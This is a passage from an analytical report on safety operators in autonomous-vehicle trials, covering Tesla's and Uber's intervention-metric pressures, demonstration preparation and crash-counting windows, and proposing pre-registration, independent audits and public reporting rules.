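At 2:05 a.m. on 30 March 2025, an operator phoned Medrano after a crash. Medrano says he had asked for leave days earlier because he was exhausted, and that he took the call in his sleep. He laughed and gave her unsafe advice, and she stayed for an hour at the scene, where an allegedly drunk stranger approached her. The next day, he told human resources that he didn't remember the call. By his account, a representative suggested setting his phone to "Do Not Disturb", which would have left the night shift with nobody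 to call.

Kenney (2026) reports in *New Lawsuit From Tesla Manager Calls Self-Driving EVs 'Rolling Hazards'* that another vehicle sideswiped the test car. The crash is therefore not evidence that the operator or the software failed. Medrano blames understaffing for what happened afterwards. According to Engadget's *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*, he also says that when he complained about his workload, the director told him, "I don't get the impression you're drowning".

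Tesla fired him on 1 May 2025. According to the complaint, the director faulted him for not delegating, and Tesla then flew in two team leads from Dallas to help his successor. If that is true, it suggests Tesla also thought the job was too big for one person.

Tesla did not respond to The Independent. The court scheduled a first pretrial conference for 19 November 2026, according to SlashGear's *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit*, but courts don't usually settle disputed facts at that stage. Medrano wants his job, back pay and a lost stock award, and he now works for a rival electric-vehicle company. But much of his case depends on emails and chat messages, and Tesla could easily show if they were false or incomplete.

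Even a ratio of 15 to 1 would not guarantee good supervision. The NTSB reported 254 operators and 16 supervisors at Uber's Tempe site, about 16 operators per supervisor, and the supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Tesla would have needed two or three managers in Houston to meet its stated baseline, and someone would still have had to check that they watched the clips.

### Fewer interventions for a better figure

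Uber was aiming for 13 miles per intervention in Arizona and had not reached that target by March 2018, according to a New York Times investigation from that month. Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash* summarises the investigation, which was based on 100 pages of internal documents and on people familiar with Uber's operations. The Times's documents are the only source for the number. In a reply to Time magazine, quoted on Ridesharing Forum's *Uber Metrics for Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, Uber called miles per intervention one of many metrics it used to follow the system's progress and, without context, possibly one of the least useful.

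The Times also reported that Khosrowshahi planned to visit the Phoenix test site in April 2018, where the team hoped to drive him through difficult conditions without an intervention. Business Insider described the plan separately, citing seven current and former employees and internal documents. Staff called it "Dara's ride", and some of them said that the unit's leaders feared he would cancel the whole project. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that Khosrowshahi called off the April visit and that Uber said this had nothing to do with the crash.

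These cars were unlikely to complete a ride without an intervention. If interventions came at random and the ride was as long as Uber's 11.2-mile test route in Tempe, a car that met the target of 13 miles per intervention would finish without one 42 percent of the time. Miller wrote that operators were taking over every one to three miles. At one intervention every three miles, the chance would be about 2 percent. To give Khosrowshahi a ride without interventions, Uber would have needed much better software, an easy route, a lot of luck or an operator who held back from taking over. The published accounts don't establish which of these the team was counting on.

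The best evidence that the figures put pressure on operators comes from Uber. According to Business Insider, Uber acknowledged in its November 2018 safety report that some of its earlier ways of measuring progress had created "perverse incentives". Business Insider explains that if managers care too much about miles driven without human help, employees may feel pressured not to take control when they should. A company has little to gain from admitting this. But Uber admitted only to an incentive, and no operator in these accounts describes seeing a hazard and choosing not to intervene in order to protect the figures.

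Some former employees blamed bonuses that rewarded reaching milestones quickly. Uber said that only a few people had been eligible and that it had ended the scheme. The known criteria for operators' bonuses did not include miles or interventions. When staff asked Khosrowshahi about the investigation, he replied that "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*, but this admission was too general to confirm any particular claim.

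Miller has since made the accusation more directly in The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019). He says that miles per disengagement gives safety drivers a reason not to disengage in unsafe situations, and that companies use absurd definitions to erase thousands of safety-related disengagements. He was then chief safety officer at Pronto, which was developing driver-assistance systems for trucks and promoting its own gradual approach, so criticism of driverless programmes also suited his employer. California's records support his point that definitions are inconsistent, but they can't show why a driver didn't disengage.

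Uber's own numbers are evidence against any general reluctance to intervene. *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress* (Morris, 2017) reports leaked figures for one week in March 2017, when drivers intervened every 0.8 miles on average but prevented a serious accident only about every 200 miles, or roughly once in 250 interventions. A law professor quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* thought the drivers were regularly intervening out of caution. A year later, they were still taking over every few miles, although the figure embarrassed the company. If operators did hold back, they probably did so in borderline cases or when someone important was in the car, and an average over thousands of miles would not reveal that.

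### Later interventions for better data

The allegation about late takeovers mainly concerns Tesla. In 2024, Business Insider interviewed test drivers from Project Rodeo, a Tesla programme that explores the limits of FSD. Drivers on its "critical intervention" team said Tesla had trained them to wait as long as possible before taking over. Unlike Uber's alleged pressure over miles and figures, this would be a direct instruction about when to take over.

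The engineers have a real reason for it, because an early takeover hides what the software would have done. In the invented drive, the operator brakes before the ADS has reacted. If she had waited another second, the engineers would have known whether the car was going to stop for the man or hit him, but they can't tell that from the road recording.

Experts consulted by Business Insider objected that waiting to take over could endanger other drivers, and an operator who aims for the last safe moment will sometimes miss it. After an early takeover, engineers can replay the event in simulation to learn much of what they want to know about what the car would have done without it. They have to make assumptions about how other people would have moved, and some will be wrong, but an error in a simulation doesn't hurt anyone. Engineers can test manoeuvres they can't simulate well on a closed track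 with a dummy.

Medrano's lawsuit may not be a second source for the claim about late takeovers, which SlashGear attributes to the suit but The Independent attributes to Business Insider's earlier reporting. Medrano supervised operators who did this work, so he could presumably testify about their training. For now, the claim depends mostly on the drivers' accounts, which are specific and first-hand but don't establish how long drivers waited or whether anyone was hurt as a result.

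As in the threshold model, waiting also improves the headline metric, even if nobody intends it to, so it is easy to confuse wanting data with wanting a good figure. An investigator could try to tell them apart by looking at what a team did after a frightening takeover. A team that wanted data would study the recording, while one that wanted a good figure would be more likely to question whether the driver had needed to intervene.

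Uber also varied its takeover rules with the purpose of the drive. The Times reported that one group of operators near Phoenix put the cars through "stress" situations that would have ended in a crash without the operators. A second group carried customers, and Uber encouraged those operators to take over to prevent small discomforts such as hard braking or a sharp turn. The first group's job doesn't imply that Uber told those operators to delay taking over. But combining the two groups' interventions would have produced an average that described neither kind of driving.

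### Preparing for an audience

A developer can also improve a demonstration without asking anything of the operator. In May 2026, Reuters reported interviews with former Tesla employees, including some who had labelled video to train FSD. According to Jacobs, in *Former Tesla employees say full self-driving is nowhere near as capable*, the employees said teams spent weeks collecting and labelling video from specific routes before the robotaxi pilot in Austin and before a 2024 event at the Warner Bros. studios. Workers marked lane lines, kerbs and traffic signals by hand so that the software would handle those streets more reliably.

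Such preparation is common in engineering, and other robotaxi companies map their streets in detail before they drive there. It stands out at Tesla because Elon Musk, the chief executive, has presented FSD as a general solution that doesn't need the detailed maps his competitors use. A spectator at Warner Bros. who believed this would have expected the car to drive equally well a few miles away. The employees' account gives reason to doubt that it would have done so in 2024, but it doesn't show how well the software drives now that Tesla has removed most of its monitors in Texas.

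One worker said that measures such as how often drivers had to intervene went "up and down like the stock market" with each software update. If so, a demonstration using the best recent version would make the system look better than it usually is, even if nobody had prepared the streets beforehand.

At Uber, preparations for a public demonstration affected the driving software. In November 2017, a product manager asked engineers to allow only one "bad experience" per ride at the demonstration, which was planned for the end of 2018. Two days later, according to emails seen by Business Insider, engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. They said this was for safety, because a sudden manoeuvre could cause a crash if other drivers were not paying attention. An employee pointed out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother.

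The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that Uber suppressed hard braking for the demonstration. Uber gave investigators the same explanation the engineers gave in their email, and it had good reason to worry about false alarms. It may have had both motives, since an engineer who already considers hard braking dangerous has little reason to resist a request for a smoother ride.

### Encouragement to take over early

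Some developers have told their operators to intervene early, as Apple did with its cautious takeover policy. Uber encouraged operators who carried customers to do the same, though for comfort. But none of these accounts describes a company that paid or promoted operators for taking over early.

After the crash, Uber came closest to recommending that operators get credit for precautionary takeovers. Its internal audit advised the company to recognise safe behaviour and to revise how it measured operators' performance, to ensure attentiveness "while incentivizing safety". The NTSB's account of the audit doesn't specify whether that included credit for precautionary takeovers.

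Miller, who had previously worked at Waymo, held it up as a better example. He complained in his email that Uber had essentially ignored an incident in which a car drove along a pavement until he spoke up. He wrote that he would not have been surprised if Waymo had grounded its entire fleet for weeks after such an incident. This was a former employee's expectation, not a record of what Waymo did. Still, an operator would notice whether her managers stop the cars when she reports a serious fault.

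In November 2018, Uber promised to develop better safety metrics than disengagements and miles driven. Koopman welcomed the promise on his blog, Safe Autonomy (2018), but also wanted Uber to publish data on its operators, including how often they became distracted and whether the breaks and monitoring were working.

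## How a trial should be reported and audited

A reader needs several things before trusting a trial's figures, including the data on operators that Koopman wanted from Uber. The developer has to settle some of the others before the first drive, because a team that writes its rules after seeing the results can choose rules that make those results look better.

### What to write down before the first drive

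The developer should put its plan in a dated document and lodge it with someone outside the company, such as the city or a university. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for the same reason. The plan should cover:

- The route, with the hours, the weather limits and the number of runs. Otherwise the team can quietly drop a junction where the car does badly.
- The software version. Engineers have to fix a dangerous fault as soon as they find it, so the version can't stay frozen for months, but each update should start a new count.
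- The rules for taking over. A reader can't judge whether an operator missed an intervention without knowing when she should have made one.
- The definitions of events. In Iowa, stopping a bus from running a red light did not count as safety-critical unless it took an abrupt manoeuvre.
- The planned analysis, including the headline metric and how the team will average it. The average that the Ohio project published left out every run without a disengagement.

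John Scanlon, a safety researcher at Waymo, told Reuters (2026) that this kind of work needs "very specific research questions and very specific conclusions". The team can still add analyses later if it labels them as additions.

### What to publish afterwards

The United States already has a usable model for reporting crashes. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, including prototypes with a safety operator on board (*Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, 2025). For most other items, the best examples come from individual trials.

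| What to publish | Why a reader needs it | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure, by type of road and software version | Turns events into rates | California's monthly mileage reports |
| Every intervention, by type and with the operator's reason | Separates faults from caution | Iowa's voice notes; Munich's five classes |
| Missed interventions, or an estimate of them | Shows how well the crew supervised | Fairfax's comparison of shuttle positions with traffic lights |
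| Crashes, including those soon after a takeover | Shows where both the ADS and the crew failed | NHTSA's order |
| Changes of software, route or crew | Separates progress from easier conditions | Software version in NHTSA's crash reports |
| All runs, including abandoned ones | Stops the team from showing only its best | Ohio's count of 331 runs |

Exposure, such as distance driven, is easy to record but often goes unreported. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority counted 681 reported collisions involving automated vehicles in the city between July 2021 and May 2025, but the distance each company had driven there was not public. The count could therefore reflect poor driving or high mileage.

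Abandoned runs matter because crews tend to give up when the car is doing badly. If a crew turns back after three interventions in ten minutes and the team files the run as a technical failure, the report loses some of its most useful data.

### How an auditor can check the records

An auditor should start with the car's control data, because the car records them whether or not the crew remembers to write anything down.

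1. The auditor obtains the raw record of the whole trial, with times for the driving mode, steering force, pedal positions and odometer.
2. A program lists every change from automated to manual driving. It also lists every push on the wheel or pedals above a threshold that the plan specified.
3. The auditor pairs each item on the list with the nearest entry in the crew's log, allowing for clocks that differ by a few seconds.
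4. For each item without an entry, the auditor watches the video to see whether it was a planned handover, an accidental touch or an intervention that nobody logged.
5. The auditor compares the odometer reading at the end of each run with the reading at the start of the next. A gap means that the car drove somewhere the report doesn't mention.

The developer still supplies the data, so the auditor should collect them every day, before anyone has much time or reason to edit them. Data on some events also never reach the developer. Senators Markey and Blumenthal point out in a letter to NHTSA (Senator Markey's office, 2026) that a crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it. Police records and complaints from the public can supply some of the missing data.

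Control data can't reveal missed interventions, because the operator did nothing. To find them, reviewers from outside the developer need to watch video without knowing what the crew did or how the developer classified it. Clips of interventions should stop just before the operator touches the controls. The auditor should draw the other clips at random from driving in which nobody intervened. Two reviewers should separately decide whether the operator should have taken over under the trial's rules, and a third should settle disagreements.

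Reviewers also miss things, and the auditor can measure how often by including clips in which an operator is known to have missed an intervention. Video can also show less than the operator could see. In Tempe, the recording was much darker than the view from the driver's seat, so a reviewer might have excused an operator for missing someone she could have seen.

The results of counterfactual replay depend heavily on the simulator. In the replay of the invented drive, the car stopped just short of the man. If the real software had taken a fifth of a second longer to brake than the simulated software, the car would have travelled another 2.2 metres before braking and hit him at about 12 km/h. The intervention would then have been safety-critical instead of precautionary.

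An auditor should run each replay several times, varying the detection times, braking forces and movements of other people, and publish how many interventions are classified differently as a result. Each replay should use the same software version as the car and start before the operator first touches the controls. The auditor should also simulate some stretches of driving in which nobody intervened. If the simulated car doesn't brake where the real one did, its predictions about interventions deserve little trust.

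*Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (2020) describes a similar check, in which an assessor repeats tests that the developer has already run. The results can differ even when the developer has been honest. For example, the developer may have reported its worst result, with a long delay in detecting an object, while the assessor happened to get a better one.

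The last check is on the operators. According to the NTSB, an external review that Uber commissioned after the Tempe crash recommended periodic, unannounced checks on them. Unlike Uber's earlier spot-checks, these should be random, to show how common phone use is. If operators use a phone on 5 percent of shifts, a random check of 60 shifts has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case. Someone outside the operators' line of management should choose the shifts and watch the recordings.

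### A worked audit

In a hypothetical trial, a developer reports 40 interventions in 10,000 km, or one every 250 km. The auditor compares the log with the control data and finds 12 more occasions when an operator braked or steered to correct the car but nobody logged it. The corrected total is 52, or one every 192 km. The crew may have been too busy to log them, but the published distance between interventions was still 30 percent too high.

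Two reviewers then watch a random tenth of the driving without interventions, about 1,000 km. They find 3 places where the rules required a takeover and nobody took over, which suggests about 30 in the whole trial. Because this estimate is based on only 3 cases, its 95 percent range is wide, from roughly 6 to 88.

| Evidence | Events | km per event |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's log | 40 | 250 |
| Log and control data | 52 | 192 |
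| With estimated missed interventions | About 82 (58 to 140) | About 122 (71 to 172) |

The audit reflects worse on the operators than on the software. If the rules required all 52 interventions, the operators took over in only about 63 percent of the situations where they should have. The range is again wide, from 37 to 90 percent, but even at 90 percent they would have missed one in ten.

If the reviewers instead watched three tenths of the driving and found 9 missed interventions, the estimate would still be 30, but the range would narrow to about 14 to 57. If they had found none in the first tenth, the whole trial could still have contained up to about 30. If they caught only eight in ten of the test clips, the estimate would rise from 30 to about 38.

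The two operators can also serve as separate observers. Biologists use the same idea to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking some and seeing how many of the marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose that during one week of the trial the primary operator notes 40 hazards, the second operator notes 36, and 30 appear on both lists. The primary operator noted 30 of her colleague's 36, or five in six. If she noted five in six of all the hazards, the total was

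40 × 36 ÷ 30 = 48

Together they noted 46 different hazards, so this method suggests that both overlooked about two.

The estimate of 48 hazards is probably too low. If both operators missed ten more hazards for the same reason, neither list would change and the estimate would still be 48, although the real number was 58. Conversation between the operators can also lower the estimate. When the second operator calls out "pedestrian", the primary operator may add a hazard that she hadn't seen herself. If her list of 40 included all 36 of her colleague's hazards, the estimate would fall to 40.

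The second operator must never withhold a warning in order to keep the lists separate. Having two reviewers watch the recordings separately avoids this problem, though both can still miss the same things.

### How many seconds after a takeover?

A trial report also has to specify how long after a takeover a crash still counts against the ADS. A rule that counted only crashes with the ADS engaged at impact could have excluded the Tempe crash, because the operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

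Companies can choose which crashes to count in the safety figures they publish. Reuters reports that Tesla counts a crash if FSD was on at the time or had been on within the previous five seconds, whereas the federal order uses 30 seconds. Tesla's figures cover customers who supervise their own cars, but trials with safety operators have the same counting problem.

In another invented example, a fleet drives 20 million km and has 20 crashes that meet the federal rule. The software was on in 12, had switched off within the five seconds before the crash in 3, and had switched off earlier in 5. Under the federal rule, the fleet has one crash every million km. The five-second rule counts only 15 of the crashes, or one every 1.33 million km, so the fleet's distance per crash looks a third better with no change in its driving.

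In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman quotes Tesla's explanation that five seconds covers the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control. That is reasonable for the takeover itself, since drivers in real cars took about a second on average to respond to a request. But some failures can cause a crash after more than five seconds. If the software stops the car in a live traffic lane, the driver may take over and still be trying to get moving when another vehicle hits the car ten seconds later.

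A 30-second window includes that crash, and probably also some that have nothing to do with the software. At 40 km/h, a car travels about 330 metres in that time and may already be on another street. A regulator looking for early signs of a defect can tolerate a few irrelevant crashes. The developer should publish the number of seconds between takeover and impact for every crash, so that readers comparing crash rates can apply their own limit.

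Reuters doesn't report how many crashes the shorter window removes from Tesla's figures, but it does report the effect of another choice of definition. Tesla compared its own crashes in which an airbag inflated with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, many of which were less severe. On that basis, Teslas using FSD or the older Autopilot drove ten times as far between crashes as the average driver. When a former NHTSA statistician used only airbag crashes for both groups, the advantage fell to about three times.

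Even the lower figure doesn't show that the software is three times safer, because the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, and newer cars have more safety features. Tesla argues that the towing data were the closest available match in severity. It also says its most direct comparison is between Teslas using FSD and Teslas driven manually, which it measures in the same way. That comparison removes much of the age problem, but drivers may still switch FSD off where traffic looks difficult.

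### Who can demand the records

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads. It wanted NHTSA to evaluate these assessments continually and to check that they provided for adequate monitoring of operators. It also recommended that Arizona require an application with a plan for crashes and inattentive operators, and have a group of experts review it before granting a permit. It asked the states' association of motor vehicle administrators to give other states the same advice.

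NHTSA (2020) declined, replying that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information for safety and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest approach for the time being. It promised to reconsider the recommendations once there was more agreement.

This reply has some merit, because a regulator that can't evaluate a report may give false reassurance by accepting it. But comparable reports from every developer would have been a good way to reach agreement on how to measure software. None of the 12 topics NHTSA suggested for voluntary reports was specifically about keeping a test operator attentive, which developers could have reported on without that agreement.

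NHTSA's power over crash reports is much stronger. Under the present order, which took effect in June 2025, a company must report a crash within five days if the ADS was engaged at any time in the previous 30 seconds and someone was killed or sent to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was struck, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle was towed. Other ADS crashes with more than about $1,000 of damage go into a monthly report, as do some with less. A crash can be reportable even if the company's car touched nothing, for instance if its sudden braking contributed to a collision between other road users. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

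Under NHTSA's Standing General Order on crash reporting, companies may ask the agency to keep confidential three items that an auditor would want: the software version, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the written account of what happened. The order also doesn't require companies to report mileage, so the public can't calculate crash rates from the reports. It excludes everything short of a crash, including cases where a safety operator brakes in time to prevent one. For a trial with operators on board, the reports therefore mostly cover crashes that both the automated driving system and the crew failed to prevent, plus crashes that other drivers caused.

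Senator Markey's office asked NHTSA in June 2026 to require reporting of mileage, fleet size, road type, traffic violations, unplanned stops and the data behind any public safety claim. NHTSA has fairly described the order as an early-warning tool for defects. The order runs for three years from its issue, which NHTSA dates to 24 April 2025. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, the agency planned a rule to make the reporting permanent, and Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) lists that rule as still in progress in July 2026.

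NHTSA has also dropped a broader plan to evaluate and oversee automated vehicles through a voluntary national programme. It proposed the plan in January 2025, in *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, and withdrew it in June 2026. A month later, it announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the first performance standards, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). The consortium's work could eventually produce the agreement that NHTSA said in 2020 was missing.

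Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to monitor how authorised self-driving vehicles perform and to publish their conclusions. A company commits an offence if it withholds safety information or gives false information, and the Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. These powers concern vehicles authorised as self-driving, so they mostly do not cover ordinary trials with a safety operator.

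*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Reed and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Department for Transport that predates the Act, describes how such monitoring could work. It combines "lagging" measures of harm, such as collisions, with "leading" measures of risk, such as near misses and red-light violations. Leading events provide data sooner, but nobody has yet established how well they predict injuries. The operator of the vehicles would collect the data, the manufacturer would calculate the rates, and the regulator would compare them with human driving.

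Only the manufacturer and the authorities would see an individual company's comparison, while the public would see totals for the whole scheme. This could reduce the pressure on companies to compete publicly on one figure. It would also prevent outsiders from checking individual companies, which is a serious drawback if the regulator is weak. If trials divided the work in the same way, the raw data would need an independent check, since the manufacturer both processes the figures and has the most to gain from them.

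By contrast, San Francisco's proposal would make nearly all the reports public. SFCTA would let companies run larger fleets, drive faster and use busier streets only if they met limits on collisions, unplanned stops, obstruction of emergency services and disengagements. To start driverless operation, a company would need to drive 2 million miles with a safety driver and have no more than one disengagement every 200 miles. SFCTA calls its limits placeholders. As with other disengagement limits, this one is easier to meet if the safety driver is reluctant to intervene.

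SFCTA's treatment of crashes during testing is better. It argues that a car with a trained operator on board should crash less often than a typical driver, so a higher rate is a warning sign about the whole operation. Chance still strongly affects whether a company exceeds the limits. SFCTA tested the scheme on a hypothetical company, which exceeded the limit for property damage after one collision in 309,000 driverless miles. A company whose true rate was exactly at the limit would have about a one in three chance of the same result.

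SFCTA answers that the scheme is meant to manage risk rather than prove safety, and that the regulator should use its judgement and explain its decisions in writing. That is sensible, but San Francisco has little power over automated vehicles on its streets, so the state would have to adopt the scheme.

### Cost, secrecy, surveillance and gaming

Developers can object to the expense of all this. In the invented audit, the review would add about a tenth to the crew's working hours. At an average of 25 km/h, the two reviewers would spend 80 hours between them watching their 1,000 km, and the two operators would have spent 800 hours between them driving the full 10,000 km. Careful replays cost more because engineers have to rebuild each scene, but an auditor can replay a random sample. A small university trial would take less time to review. At the same speed, one person could watch all 236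 automated kilometres of the Munich test in about ten hours.

Companies have good reason to protect trade secrets, since raw sensor data can reveal how their software works. An auditor can examine such data under a confidentiality agreement and publish only counts, rates and short descriptions. Companies often ask for more secrecy than that. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority found that the first reports under California's 2025 rules for passenger services were heavily redacted, and that the state had left some confidentiality claims undecided for more than three years. According to Senator Markey's office, Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts details from its federal crash reports, which suggests that its competitors can accept publishing such details.

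A regulator could give the company a deadline to justify keeping information secret, and the information would become public if the company failed to do so. Outsiders have few other sources, because the developer is sometimes the only party with the data needed to evaluate a technology, as Scanlon notes in a conference paper.

Operators have reason to dislike having their faces recorded all day and strangers able to watch any of the footage. Monitoring can't be optional in a trial, given the fatal crash in Tempe, but a developer can limit who sees the recordings, how long it keeps them and what it uses them for. Uber described its new camera system as a coaching tool. Operators need a written commitment that recordings will be used for coaching, with any exceptions listed. An operator who streams a television show at the wheel should face consequences, but overlooking a cyclist in heavy traffic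 should lead to a conversation and perhaps more training.

Developers may also game the new figures, as Goodhart's law predicts. A developer that wants few missed interventions can write looser rules for taking over, so that fewer situations count. Publishing the rules beforehand makes this visible. The developer can also tell operators to brake far more often than necessary, which reduces misses but may cause rear-end collisions. Hard stops and collisions should therefore be reported alongside missed interventions. The auditor should keep the choice of clips and shifts secret until the driving is over. A developer could still look for a lenient auditor, so the authority that hosts or permits the trial should choose the auditor and the developer should pay.

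### Keeping the count away from the operator

An audit makes it harder to hide interventions, but it could also make operators more nervous about intervening. The simplest protection is to keep intervention counts out of decisions about pay, promotion, shifts and dismissal. Engineers need to study each event to fix the software, but they can do this without knowing the operator's name. Managers can instead judge operators on attention, rest breaks and the quality of their notes.

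Individual feedback on missed interventions can help operators monitor better. But if managers attach penalties to the feedback, operators have a reason to stop reporting their own lapses, and reviewing a sample of a tenth of the driving won't catch most of them. A developer should therefore use the reviews for coaching and reserve discipline for deliberate violations such as phone use.

If an engineer says after every replay of a precautionary intervention that the car would have stopped anyway, the operator will learn to wait before intervening. Debriefings should start with what the operator could have known at the time. Public reports should list precautionary interventions separately, so that readers don't mistake an operator's caution for a software failure. Nobody should set a target of completing a drive without interventions, especially before a demonstration.

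An auditor can test whether these protections work by reading the bonus rules and comparing ordinary days with days when important guests were on board. Suppose operators normally intervene every 5 km on a route. A 50 km demonstration on that route with the same software should produce about ten interventions. Two or fewer would occur by chance only about 3 times in 1,000, so the auditor would then have good reason to check that day's video for missed interventions. If operators normally intervened only every 250 km, the auditor would learn almost nothing from this comparison, because most 50 km drives would have no interventions anyway.
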